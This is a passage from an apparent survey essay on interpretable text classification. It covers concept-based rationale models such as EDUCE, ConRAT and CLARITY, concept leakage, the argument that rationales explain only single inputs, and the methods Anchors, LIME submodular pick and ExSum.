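| Model | AG News accuracy (%) | AG News consistency (%) | DBpedia accuracy (%) | DBpedia consistency (%) |
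|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, full text | 92.1 | – | 98.8 | – |
| Ten concepts, no concept classifier | 88.2 | 31.0 | 97.4 | 25.9 |
| The same, with a penalty on each concept present | 86.3 | 56 | 96.5 | 44 |
| EDUCE | 87.5 | 78 | 97.0 | 82.4 |

On AG News, EDUCE is 4.6 points less accurate than the ordinary network. Reducing each article to ten yes-or-no values accounts for 3.9 of these points, and keeping the concepts distinct accounts for the other 0.7. High consistency is easy to achieve at the expense of accuracy. With a much heavier penalty on each concept present, consistency on AG News reached 89%, but accuracy fell to 53% and articles had an average of only 0.5 concepts present.

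Some of the AG News concepts are easy to name. One includes "the dollar dipped to a four-week low against the euro" and "six-year deal worth about $40 million", and another contains phrases about sport. Bouchacourt and Denoyer describe a third as less clearly defined. A fourth consists largely of datelines, such as "lourdes, france" and "new york -", which are consistent but give little indication of an article's topic.

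DBpedia is a harder case for the method, despite its higher consistency. One concept's excerpts include "is a top 50 company", "is a genus of crane fly" and "was a type viia u-boat". They share a grammatical form that does not distinguish companies from insects or submarines. The model still classified 97% of the entries correctly, so the combination of concepts switched on probably indicates the category. Such a combination can work as a code, much like a full stop used to mean "positive", and a consistency score will not detect this.

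The beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used gave clearer concepts. Bouchacourt and Denoyer trained one model to predict all five ratings. Of the words it selected for one concept, 97% came from passages about appearance, and for another concept, 92% came from passages about smell. The appearance excerpts are mostly praise, such as "beautiful golden-amber color". This makes sense because the model's last step never receives the words, so a concept that meant only "mentions appearance" would not help to predict a rating. The model's error was 0.0119, compared with 0.0089 for a network given the full text.

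EDUCE was worse than the earlier models at finding the right passage for a single rating. Its precision was 81% for appearance, 79% for smell and 50% for palate, 15 to 30 points below the 2016 model. In some training runs, EDUCE learned a concept for numbers, as in "12 ounce bottle".

### Several rationales, each with a weight

In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) objected that a model of the 2016 type makes one selection to explain a whole judgement, although people who rate a beer usually weigh several things against each other. Their model, ConRAT, selects $K$ excerpts, one for each concept, and adds up what they contribute.

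A generator places $K$ masks on the review. Each mask uncovers one run of words of a fixed length, such as 20, so the generator only has to choose where the run begins. A selector then gives each excerpt a presence score $s_k$, which is 1 if the review discusses the concept and 0 if it doesn't. Finally, a predictor reads the excerpts and computes label scores $P_k$ for each of them. The prediction is

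$$p(y \mid x) = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k s_k P_k\right)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of concept $k$, which is the same for every review.

Suppose a beer review has one excerpt on appearance and another on taste, and each excerpt's score is its "positive" score minus its "negative" score. If the appearance excerpt scores 2 with a weight of 0.5, and the taste excerpt scores −1 with a weight of 1.5, the total is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, which gives "positive" a probability of 38%. A reader can see that appearance counted in the beer's favor, that taste counted against it, and that the model gives taste three times the weight of appearance.

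Unlike EDUCE's last step, this predictor takes the words of each excerpt as input, so a concept can cover appearance in general, whether or not the reviewer liked it. However, the weight $\alpha_k$ doesn't determine how the model interprets a particular phrase about appearance. That depends on a recurrent network, which is as hard to understand as the 2016 encoder.

Two penalties discourage the masks from all covering the same evidence. The first applies to overlapping words:

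$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \lVert M M^{T} - \ell I \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $M$ is one mask, with a 1 for every uncovered word. The length of an excerpt is $\ell$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Row $j$, column $k$ of $MM^T$ is the number of words that masks $j$ and $k$ both uncover. The diagonal entries are normally $\ell$, so subtracting $\ell I$ leaves only the overlaps between different masks. The penalty is the sum of the squared overlaps. Two excerpts that share 5 words add $2 \times 5^2 = 50$, because the overlap appears twice in the matrix, and two that share 10 words add 200.

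Excerpts from different sentences can still make the same point, so the other penalty is the average similarity between the vectors that represent the excerpts. In a test with five ten-word concepts, removing either penalty lowered the average F1 score against human marks from 26.9 to 18.4 or less, but raised accuracy by more than a point. Antognini and Faltings attribute the rise in accuracy to spurious correlations.

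Both penalties compare excerpts from the same review, so unlike EDUCE's concept classifier, neither requires concept 3 to be about the same thing in two different reviews. ConRAT relies on its generator for this consistency, since the generator uses the same parameters to place the masks in every review.

### How well the excerpts match people's

Antognini and Faltings trained ConRAT only on the overall ratings of beers, then checked whether its concepts matched the five things that people had marked in the reviews: appearance, aroma, palate, taste and the overall verdict. They trained the single-selection models separately on the ratings for each of these. The best of those models was always invariant rationalization, the method of Chang and colleagues. Average F1 scores were:

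| Words per excerpt | Lei and colleagues' model | Invariant rationalization | ConRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 25.5 | 28.0 |
| 20 | 24.9 | 34.8 | 44.9 |

With 20-word excerpts, ConRAT leads by ten points on average, although it was not trained on the ratings for individual aspects. Its lead is 21.5 points for the overall verdict and between 6 and 8 points for the other four aspects. With five-word excerpts, it is slightly behind. Lei and colleagues' model scores poorly here partly because Antognini and Faltings kept the natural correlations between ratings, which the 2016 experiment had reduced.

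The result of 44.9 needs qualifying, partly because ConRAT learned from a teacher model as well as from the ratings. The teacher was an ordinary network that read whole reviews and was right 91.4% of the time, and training rewarded ConRAT for giving similar outputs. The teacher improved ConRAT's accuracy but apparently not its excerpts. With five ten-word concepts, removing the teacher lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 86.5% but left F1 almost unchanged.

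Antognini and Faltings also trained ten concepts, kept the five that overlapped least with the others, and matched these to the five aspects by hand. With only five concepts trained, F1 was 41.4, so training extra concepts and pruning them accounts for about a third of the ten-point lead. But with 20 concepts pruned to five, F1 fell to 32.8, below invariant rationalization. Twenty excerpts of 20 words make 400 words, and the average review has 184, so the excerpts have to overlap. Five and ten concepts worked well for reviews with five known aspects, but in most datasets nobody knows the right number in advance.

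Even when a concept finds the right passage, its score may be wrong. Antognini and Faltings checked whether each concept's score predicted the rating for the matching aspect. It did in 84% to 92% of reviews with ten-word excerpts, but in only 68% to 81% with 20-word excerpts, which gave the best F1. The 68% was for appearance, so a positive score for a 20-word excerpt on appearance is weak evidence that the reviewer liked how the beer looked.

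With $K = 1$, ConRAT reduces to a rationale model that makes a single selection. Antognini and Faltings tested this version on electronics reviews whose writers had listed pros and cons. It reached an F1 of 41.3, compared with 23.8 for the 2016 model and 36.6 for the best ConRAT with several concepts. So some of ConRAT's advantage over earlier models must come from parts of its design other than the concepts.

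### What stays the same from one input to the next

Trained models, including the 2016 generator, use the same parameters for every input. Unlike that generator, EDUCE and ConRAT have some parameters that a person can read. In EDUCE, these are the word scores that determine whether a concept is present and the weights that connect concepts to labels, while in ConRAT they are the $K$ concept weights. ConRAT also applies the same concept-detection networks to every review, but their parameters are not readable.

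The excerpts are still specific to one input, as are the decisions about which concepts are present and, in ConRAT, the score of each excerpt. An explanation of one prediction combines this information with what is the same for every input. For example, it might show that certain words led the model to mark "economy" as present in an article, and that "economy" always adds 3 to the score for Business.

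Like the 2016 model, neither EDUCE nor ConRAT explains why it picked a particular excerpt. Their concepts also have no labels. To learn that a slot stands for finance, someone has to read its excerpts from many articles and find what they have in common. Antognini and Faltings acknowledge that nothing prevents ConRAT from relying on spurious correlations.

### Phrases from the training data

*SELFEXPLAIN* (Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues, 2021) uses "concept" differently, to mean a phrase taken from a grammatical analysis of a sentence. The method adds two layers to a pretrained classifier. The local layer scores each phrase in the input by how much it contributes to the predicted label. The global layer searches all the phrases in the training data and returns those most similar to the input.

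One film review mentions that the Iditarod sled race lasts for days and ends with "this just felt like it did". The classifier predicted "negative". The local layer returned "for days", and the global layer returned "exploitation piece" and "heart attack".

The layer retrieves a new set of phrases for each input to explain that input's label, so the explanation is still instance-level, although Rajagopal and colleagues call it global because the phrases come from the training data. They also call the phrases "influential", but the layer ranks them by similarity, which doesn't show that the classifier would have predicted a different label without them in its training data.

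Adding the layers lowered accuracy in only one case, by 0.2 points, when one of the two pretrained networks sorted questions by type. On film-review sentences, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.6% with one network and from 94.8% to 95.1% with the other. It is not very surprising that accuracy held up, because the final label still comes from a summary of the whole sentence and doesn't have to depend on the phrases.

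Fourteen graduate students compared SelfExplain's explanations of 50 predictions with those of two older methods, and rated SelfExplain's more understandable and a better justification of the label. In a test with 16 examples, three people predicted the model's decisions 22% better on average when they had its explanations.

Rajagopal and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the explanations alone. It reached 93% accuracy with the retrieved phrases, compared with 90% for a classifier trained on the full text. They suggest that the retrieved phrases help to disambiguate the input. Label leakage, which Hase and colleagues found in written explanations, could also account for the result. The search starts from SelfExplain's summary of the sentence, and the retrieved phrases are trained to predict the label. Phrases like "empty theatres" and "tumble weed" may therefore only reflect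 the prediction of a classifier that is right about 95% of the time.

One example shows an advantage of the global layer. Changing "a very charming and often affecting journey" to "a charming and often affecting journey of people" altered the top local phrases but not the phrases the global layer retrieved.

### CLARITY: from spans to concepts

Researchers working on images had meanwhile developed concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have labeled and then predict the answer from those concepts. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) combined this idea with rationales. Its model, CLARITY, selects a continuous span of text, maps it to a list of concept values between 0 and 1, and predicts the label from those values. Like EDUCE and ConRAT, it learns its concepts without labels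 for them.

The accuracy cost is much smaller than it was for EDUCE. With BERT as the underlying network, results for CLARITY and the ordinary classifier are within 0.2 points of each other on four datasets:

| Dataset | BERT accuracy (%) | CLARITY with BERT, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CEBaB (restaurant reviews) | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 96.2 | 96.2 |

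With RoBERTa-large, CLARITY was 0.9 points behind on the restaurant reviews and level or slightly ahead on the other three datasets.

Part of the reason may be that CLARITY's bottleneck is wider. EDUCE sorted DBpedia entries into 14 categories using ten yes-or-no values, while CLARITY used 200 concepts with graded values for the same task. When Bailleux and colleagues limited CLARITY to ten concepts, accuracy fell by 3.2%.

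The reported increase in training time, up to 3.5 times, is between CLARITY built on DistilBERT and CLARITY built on the much larger RoBERTa-large, so it mostly reflects the size of the network. Larger networks also gave less stable rationales. On a scale where 1 means that the selected words hardly changed during training, DistilBERT scored 0.82 and RoBERTa-large 0.58. An optional component that models interactions between concepts improved accuracy on complex examples by 2.1%, but added 18% to training time and made the explanations less clear.

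The most serious drawback is that the concepts may not have separate meanings. Bailleux and colleagues found that the ten most active ones all switched on in exactly the same 20 examples. One concept had a value of 0.87 or 0.88 whether the restaurant review was about food, service, ambiance or noise. In four of five test cases, changing any single top concept left the probability of "positive" near 1. They conclude that the concepts may work more like a group vote.

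CLARITY penalizes concepts for being too similar, but the penalty compares the concepts' weights, not the examples in which they occur, so ten concepts can have very different weights and still be active in the same reviews. EDUCE's classifier tests the excerpts instead. CLARITY has no equivalent because all its concepts share one span.

The span also guarantees less than a 2016 rationale does. The 2016 encoder received only the selected words, whereas CLARITY runs the whole text through BERT and then keeps the vectors of the selected words. Since BERT computes each word's vector from the words around it, unselected words can still affect the prediction.

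### Information that gets past the concepts

Graded concept values can contain information beyond what the concepts' names describe. Suppose a model gives "noisy" a value of 0.61 in positive reviews and 0.64 in negative ones. A reader would take both to mean that the restaurant is probably noisy, but the classifier can use the difference to predict the label. Researchers call this leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that it also occurs with yes-or-no concepts, though less strongly.

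Some models also let information bypass the concepts. CLARITY has an optional shortcut that gives the final classifier BERT's summary of the whole text along with the concept values. When the shortcut is on, the concepts don't account for everything the classifier uses. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classifies such bypasses as a direct route for task information to reach the prediction.

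*CLMN* (Yang, 2025) measured how much accuracy a model gains by using the text directly as well as its concepts. The model predicts the sentiment of restaurant reviews using named concepts, such as food, service and noise, which people or ChatGPT had labeled in the training data. It makes one prediction by applying logical rules to the concepts alone and another from the concepts and the text together. With BERT, the rules were right 65.4% of the time and the combined prediction 69.3%, close to the 69.5% of BERT without concepts. With RoBERTa, the gap was wider, with 64.7% for the rules and 71.6% for the combined prediction.

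CLMN answers with the combined prediction and offers the rules as the explanation. With BERT, the accuracies of the two differ by 3.9 points, so in at least 3.9% of reviews the rules must lead to a different label from the one they are supposed to explain.

Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, test whether a prediction depends on its concepts. Their model computes concept values from several layers of a pretrained network and predicts from those values. They compare removing the concepts that most support a prediction with removing the same number at random. If the targeted removal changes the output much more, the model was relying on those concepts. On toxic comments, targeted removal had a much larger effect, and the model's accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary classifier. On a dataset with many emotion labels, the model lost accuracy, especially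 for rare emotions, though starting from a network already trained on the task recovered much of the loss.

This test shows that the model uses a concept, but not that the concept means what its name suggests. After training, Ranjbar and colleagues have a language model propose the names from typical phrases and then check them against those phrases. They say that some concepts may have no clean name, and that a convincing name with little evidence can mislead people about what the model has learned.

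## 2021: the argument that a rationale explains only its own input

EDUCE and ConRAT sort phrases from many texts into shared concepts, which Sun and colleagues consider an advantage over rationales. In their 2021 review, they use the Business article from the EDUCE paper to argue that a prediction would be easier to interpret if the model reported concepts such as "economy" and "politics" along with the phrases. They write that extractive and abstractive rationales "cannot provide such high-level explanations" and are only meant to interpret individual inputs.

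They assert this in one sentence at the end of a paragraph on concepts, with no experiment, citation or example of a rationale that falls short. Other researchers have made similar remarks, also in passing. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, write that rationales explain single instances but not how models predict whole classes. Jourdan (2024) repeats the sentence in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis on fairness. In both works the sentence follows a survey of models that select words, so it applies only to extractive rationales. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023), in *REFER*, describe rationales as local explanations, one for each prediction, and contrast them with a global explanation of the whole model.

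Sun and colleagues don't set out an argument, but one can reconstruct it:

1. A rationale gives the reason for a model's output on one input.
2. A high-level explanation tells the reader how the model treats something that many inputs have in common.
3. The reason for the output on one input leaves open how the model treats other inputs.
4. Therefore a rationale cannot be a high-level explanation.

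The review says that rationales interpret individual inputs and that a concept is a meaning common to many examples. But the argument depends on the claim that the reason for one output leaves the others unexplained, and the review gives no grounds for that claim.

### One rationale, two rules

An invented example supports the argument. Classifier A flags a customer's message as a complaint if it contains "refund" or "broken". Classifier B flags it only if it contains "refund". Both flag "I want a refund" and highlight "refund" as the rationale, but only A flags "It arrived broken".

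The rationale "refund" is faithful in both cases, since that word is why each classifier flagged the message. If each classifier gives "complaint" a probability of 1 for messages it flags and 0 for the rest, the rationale's ERASER scores are also perfect in both cases. Deleting "refund" lowers the probability from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 1. Keeping only "refund" leaves the probability at 1, so sufficiency is 0.

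Choosing the words more carefully wouldn't help. "I want a refund" has four words, so there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to keep some and delete the others. None of the resulting texts contains "broken", so A and B agree on all 16. A method that finds its rationale by deleting words and rerunning the classifier must highlight the same words for both. A method that examined the classifier's internal workings might detect the difference, but it couldn't highlight a word that isn't in the message.

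Some messages do give A and B different rationales. For "I want a refund because it arrived broken", a comprehensive rationale for A has to include both "refund" and "broken", since either word left behind would still produce a flag. For B it needs only "refund". But A's rationale is now the same as that of a third classifier, C, which flags only messages that contain both words. C's rationale includes both because neither word is sufficient alone. A reader who sees the two highlighted words can't tell whether the rule joins them with "or" or with "and". Ghasemi Madani and Minervini note that extractive rationales may lack details of this kind, such as the relationships between features.

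Real models raise the same problem. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini discuss the idea that models for natural language inference rely on shortcuts, such as predicting entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Given the premise "The dog chased the cat into the garden" and the hypothesis "The dog chased the cat", a model that uses this shortcut and a model that takes account of grammar will both predict entailment, and both might highlight "dog", "chased" and "cat". If the premise were "The dog was chased by the cat", only the model that uses the shortcut would still predict entailment. To find out whether a model uses such shortcuts, researchers run it on other inputs, taken from HANS, a dataset of examples on which the shortcuts fail.

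### Two meanings of "high-level"

In Sun and colleagues' sentence, "high-level" describes an explanation that holds across inputs and uses concepts instead of words. An explanation can have either property without the other.

In *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) produced all four combinations with one type of network. It has ten attention units, each learning to pick out related words, and a further attention layer that weights the units. Shi and colleagues treat each unit as a concept, which they name by looking at its words. They trained the network to sort news articles into five categories. It classified one test article, about a Boston investment firm's advertising campaign, as Business. The table compares the explanations of that prediction with those for Business articles in general. The numbers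 are concept scores, which come from the attention weights.

| | This article | All training articles predicted as Business |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "boston" is the most relevant keyword | "inc", "corp", "boston" and "massachusetts" rank highest |
| Concepts | Corporations 0.180, locations 0.116 | Corporations 0.173, locations 0.086 |

The list of words for all Business articles uses no concepts, but it holds across inputs and is still informative. In the single article, "boston" looks harmless because the firm is based there. Shi and colleagues suspected a bias because the word ranked high over the whole training set, and they found that many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. The same kind of list for film reviews had the numbers 7, 8 and 9 near the top for "positive", because reviewers often write out their rating.

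The concept scores for the single article show that "boston" counted both as part of a company's name and as a place, which highlighting the word can't show. But they describe only this article, and another Business article could have quite different scores.

An explanation that holds across inputs should help predict the network's outputs on new texts. Shi and colleagues tested this by building a very simple classifier from the word scores for each category. On test articles and reviews, it gave the same label as the original network about 85% of the time, so the word scores describe much of the network's behavior.

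Writers on explanation use these terms loosely. Jourdan's thesis calls rationales "sufficiently high-level" to be easily understood, but the same section says they don't explain whole classes, so "high-level" there seems to mean only that people can read them. Sun and colleagues say another group of methods has a "global perspective", though each explanation still covers only one prediction. These methods find the most important word in a test sentence, such as "loved" in "i loved it!", and trace it to the training sentences that most influenced its role, such as "i loved this film".

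### What selected words leave out

An extractive rationale is not high-level in either sense. Highlighting "retail sales" doesn't name the economy as a concept, so the reader has to infer it and could just as easily think of shopping. Even if the highlighted word were "economy", it would only be a quotation from the article and wouldn't indicate that the model treats "retail sales" as the same kind of evidence. The rationale also doesn't identify a rule that holds across inputs, since "refund" is compatible with the rules of both A and B.

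Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, offer a possible counterexample. An anchor is a set of words from the input, presented as a rule. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a classifier labels positive, the anchor is "not" and "bad", and the rule is that the classifier nearly always predicts "positive" when both words are present. Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for the sentence and $\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)$ for a distribution of altered copies $z$ that still contain the words of the anchor $A$. The precision of the anchor is

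$$\text{prec}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}(z \mid A)}\left[\mathbb{1}_{f(x) = f(z)}\right]$$

which is the share of altered copies that get the same label as the original. Ribeiro and colleagues require it to be at least 0.95. In its basic form, the search starts with an empty rule and adds whichever word gives the highest estimated precision, until the rule passes. If several rules pass, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, meaning the share of altered copies to which the rule applies.

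An anchor thus consists of selected words but makes a claim about other inputs, and Ribeiro and colleagues have tested that claim. It is only an apparent exception to "cannot", because the rule comes from running the classifier on many altered copies of the input, not from the words themselves. Without those runs, the same two words would be an ordinary rationale.

The 95% also applies only to sentences built like "This movie is not bad", because the copies have the same length as the original sentence, and similar words of the same grammatical type replace the ones outside the anchor. A review like "It is not just bad, it is boring" contains both words too, but the test gives little reason to expect a positive label for it.

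An anchor would not separate A from B either. Both classifiers flag every message containing "refund", so "refund" is a perfect anchor for each. An anchor gives one condition that is enough for the label, not all such conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that their rules explain a model's behavior on part of the input space, and that when a word of the anchor is missing, the user doesn't know what the model will do. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists as a limitation that anchors cannot provide insight into a model's overall behavior.

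So for extractive rationales, Sun and colleagues' "cannot" seems right in both senses if it refers to the selected words alone. This is a judgment based on the cases above, not an experimental result. The words can become part of a more general explanation when someone adds information from other inputs, either by testing the words, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, or by pooling the rationales for many texts.

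### What a written reason can claim

An abstractive rationale, by contrast, can be high-level in both senses, at least in what it states, and Sun and colleagues' own example supports this against their argument. The rationale they want for "the movie is fantastic" calls "fantastic" a very positive word, which names a concept. In their section on concepts, "positive" is the concept that groups the phrases "fantastic movie", "enjoy the movie" and "the acting is very good", and they allow that a concept can simply be a class label. The rationale also suggests the rule that a very positive word without a negation makes a text positive.

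The statement may not be true of the model. A language model usually learns to write rationales by imitating those people wrote for the same inputs. This training does not run the classifier on a second input to see whether the rule holds there.

Suppose someone trains such a writer to explain classifier B. The people who wrote the training examples think broken goods are grounds for complaint, so for "I want a refund" the writer might produce "Messages that mention a refund or something broken are complaints". This high-level explanation is a good one for A but false for B. It would look equally sensible next to either classifier's prediction, and the reader can't find the mistake from the message "I want a refund" alone.

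A false rule does have one advantage over a highlighted word, because a reader can check it against other messages. The sentence about refunds and broken goods implies that the classifier will flag "It arrived broken". B doesn't flag it, so that message refutes the rule. The highlighted word "refund" implies nothing about that message. Since 2023, researchers have tested language models' stated reasons on other inputs in much the same way.

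A written rationale can state a correct general rule. The engineer who programmed B could write "B flags messages that contain 'refund' and no others" beside any message, and it would be true, because the engineer would know the rule from the code rather than from the message. A language model might conceivably have accurate information about its own rules too, and its rationale for one input could then describe its behavior on many.

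Ribeiro and colleagues, however, assume that a complex model is too complicated to explain briefly as a whole, and warn that simple imitations of it lead users to wrong conclusions. B's one rule fits in a sentence, but a network that has learned thousands of interacting patterns may have no accurate description that short. A short written rule would then be right about some inputs and wrong about others.

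Abstractive rationales can state concepts and general rules, as Sun and colleagues' example does, so "cannot" is too strong for them. On this analysis, the argument supports a weaker conclusion, that a single prediction is not enough to establish the rule stated in its written rationale. A reader needs evidence from other inputs, or from inside the model, before relying on that rule.

### Concept models also explain single inputs

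Another objection is that rationales and concept models differ less than Sun and colleagues suggest, because concept models also give the reader excerpts from one input. Bouchacourt and Denoyer treat EDUCE's output as a local explanation, and criticize an earlier image model for not explaining a decision locally by pointing to parts of the input. Antognini and Faltings describe ConRAT's output as one rationale made up of several concepts.

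Researchers don't agree on how to classify these models either. Sun and colleagues present concept-based explanations as an alternative to rationales. Jourdan and colleagues discussed EDUCE and ConRAT under concept-based explanations in 2023, but Jourdan's 2024 thesis covers them in its section on rationales.

A reader who sees only an excerpt, such as "retail sales bounced back", without EDUCE's fixed weights or the excerpts from other articles, learns no more than they would from a rationale.

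COCKATIEL, the method of Jourdan and colleagues, keeps the two kinds of explanation apart. It works on a classifier that someone has already trained. The first step is to collect excerpts from many texts that the classifier puts in the same class. Each excerpt has a list of numbers in the network's last internal layer, and together these lists form a matrix $A$ with one row per excerpt. The method then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries, $U$ and $W$, such that

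$$A \approx U W^{T}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ records how strongly one excerpt expresses each concept.

The next step estimates how much each concept matters to the classifier. COCKATIEL multiplies the concept strengths in $U$ by random factors $M$, rebuilds the internal layer from the result and observes the output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index,

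$$S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\text{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the factors of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variation that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ changes. The index is 0 if the output doesn't depend on the concept at all, and 1 if it depends on nothing else.

Only the last step concerns a single text. COCKATIEL deletes words or clauses from the text and measures how much the strength of each concept changes, to show the reader which words express that concept.

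This procedure could in principle separate A from B. Customers who ask for a refund often mention that something is broken, so a "broken" concept might turn up in the messages each classifier labels as complaints. Changing the strength of that concept should not affect B's output, so B's index should be near 0, while A's should be clearly above 0. The method can show this difference because it varies concepts across many messages, whereas the words it highlights in "I want a refund" could be the same for both classifiers.

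### When one decision is all that matters

One could also reply that many people don't need a high-level explanation. A customer who asks why a message went to the complaints department may be satisfied with "because you asked for a refund", whatever the classifier does with messages about broken goods. Sun and colleagues come close to this point in their list of open problems, where they note that users' goals might affect which type of interpretability to use.

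According to this reply, a rationale does explain only one input, but this doesn't matter. That seems right for the customer, but the limit does matter to a developer who has to decide whether to deploy A or B, because the two classifiers will treat thousands of messages differently.

Readers may also generalize from a rationale meant for only one decision. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example in which LIME's explanation of one positive prediction showed "not" counting in favor of "positive". A user might wrongly expect the word to have the same effect in the next sentence. The explanation doesn't indicate where it stops applying, a problem they call unclear coverage. In their user study, people predicted a model's behavior on new inputs more accurately and with less effort from anchors than from LIME-type explanations.

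Even someone who cares about a single decision may want to know about other inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues also explained a model that predicts from a table of figures whether a borrower will repay a loan. In their rules, a credit score of 649 or less is enough for the model to predict a bad loan, and a score between 649 and 699 together with a loan of $5,400 to $10,000 is enough for it to predict a good one. An applicant with a score of 640 who asks for $8,000 and learns only that the credit score was the reason would not know that ten more points could have changed the prediction.

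## 2016 to 2024: building an account of the model from many local explanations

Classifiers A and B both flag messages containing "refund", but only A also flags messages containing "broken". A reader can't distinguish them from a single explanation that highlights "refund", but can with a second message. An obvious reply to Sun and colleagues is therefore to look at many explanations. Researchers have tried to turn this into a method since 2016, mostly using importance scores rather than the rationales of selection models.

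### Choosing which explanations to show

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME and warned that an explanation can be accurate near one input without being accurate for the model as a whole. To give users a wider view, they proposed showing a small number of explanations that together cover the most important words. Their procedure, called submodular pick, has three steps:

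1. Run LIME on every text in a collection, and write $W_{ij}$ for the size of the weight that word $j$ gets in the explanation of text $i$.
2. Compute the overall importance of each word, $I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$.
3. Choose texts one at a time, always adding the one that most increases the coverage of the chosen set $V$,

$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\left[\exists i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\right] I_j$$

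A word counts once, however many of the chosen explanations include it, so a second explanation with the same words adds no coverage. Choosing explanations greedily guarantees at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the procedure on two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). That classifier had learned from words in the posts' headers, such as "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them about atheism. Crowd workers saw explanations of up to six words for both classifiers' predictions on six posts, and had to guess which classifier would do better in the real world. With randomly chosen posts, 75% guessed correctly, according to the survey *Post-hoc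 Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), and the share was higher when submodular pick chose the posts.

In another experiment, people did work out a rule from a set of explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to call an animal a wolf if there was snow in the picture. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

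Snow is a single cue and obviously the wrong one. Rules that combine cues are harder to infer, and submodular pick can leave out the examples that would help. Suppose that 60 messages mention only "refund", 32 only "broken" and 4 both. As in Ribeiro and colleagues' toy example, let each relevant word have a weight of 1 and all others 0. For classifier A, the importance of "refund" is $\sqrt{64} = 8$ and that of "broken" is $\sqrt{36} = 6$. A message with both words has a coverage of 14, so the procedure picks one of those first, such as "I want a refund because it arrived broken". No other message then adds any coverage.

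Classifier C flags only messages that contain both words. Deleting words from any other message never changes C's output, so LIME highlights words only in the four messages with both. The procedure again picks one of these, and the user sees the same message with the same two words highlighted. Real LIME weights might differ in size between A and C, but a user would have to know how to interpret the difference. Messages such as "I want a refund" would clearly separate A from C, but they add no coverage. The procedure does separate A from B, since "broken" never gets any weight in B's explanations.

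Submodular pick also takes a lot of computation, according to the 2021 survey, because it needs an explanation for every text before it can choose a few. Ribeiro and colleagues report just under three seconds per explanation for one classifier on a laptop, so 10,000 texts would take about eight hours. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (2020) cites a 2019 criticism that submodular pick is limited in predicting a model's global behavior, and that the method of combining local explanations matters.

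### Grading a rule inferred from examples

People who infer a rule from a few explanations usually don't check how often it holds. In *EXSUM*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) proposed a way to check this. They compared the problem to measuring accuracy, since nobody would conclude from one correct prediction that a classifier is usually right.

Their main example is a RoBERTa network that classifies sentences from film reviews with 95.6% accuracy. SHAP, a method that estimates a word's contribution from how the output changes without it, scores each word between −1 and 1. In one positive sentence, "memorable" scores 0.48 and "for" scores −0.02. One sentence is not enough to establish that the classifier generally relies on strongly positive words and ignores words like "for".

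An ExSum rule makes such a conclusion precise. It has a condition that picks out certain words and a range in which their scores should lie. Write $a(u) = 1$ if the rule applies to the word occurrence $u$, $b(u)$ for the range and $e(u)$ for the actual score. Leaving aside a correction for very common scores, the three measures of a rule's quality are

$$\text{coverage} = P(a(u) = 1)$$

$$\text{validity} = P(e(u) \in b(u) \mid a(u) = 1)$$

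$$\text{sharpness} = 1 - P(e(u') \in b(u) \mid a(u) = 1)$$

where $u'$ is a word occurrence drawn at random from the whole dataset. Coverage is the share of words the rule applies to, and validity is how often it is right about them. Sharpness is high if few words in general have scores in the range. Without it, a rule could reach perfect validity by predicting a score between −1 and 1.

From "memorable", one might infer that more positive words, such as "flawless" and "charming", score at least as high. The table shows how that rule does, and what happens when the range is wider:

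| Predicted score | Coverage (%) | Validity (%) | Sharpness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 99.8 |
| −0.01 to 1 | 1.6 | 90.4 | 28.6 |

The first rule is wrong for 97% of the words it covers, although very positive words score that high more often than words overall, of which only 0.2% do. The wider range makes the rule valid, but it tells us little. A sharpness of 28.6% means that 71.4% of all words already have scores in that range, so knowing that a word is very positive raises the chance only to 90.4%. The other conclusion is also often wrong, since stop words, such as "the" and "of", have scores between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time.

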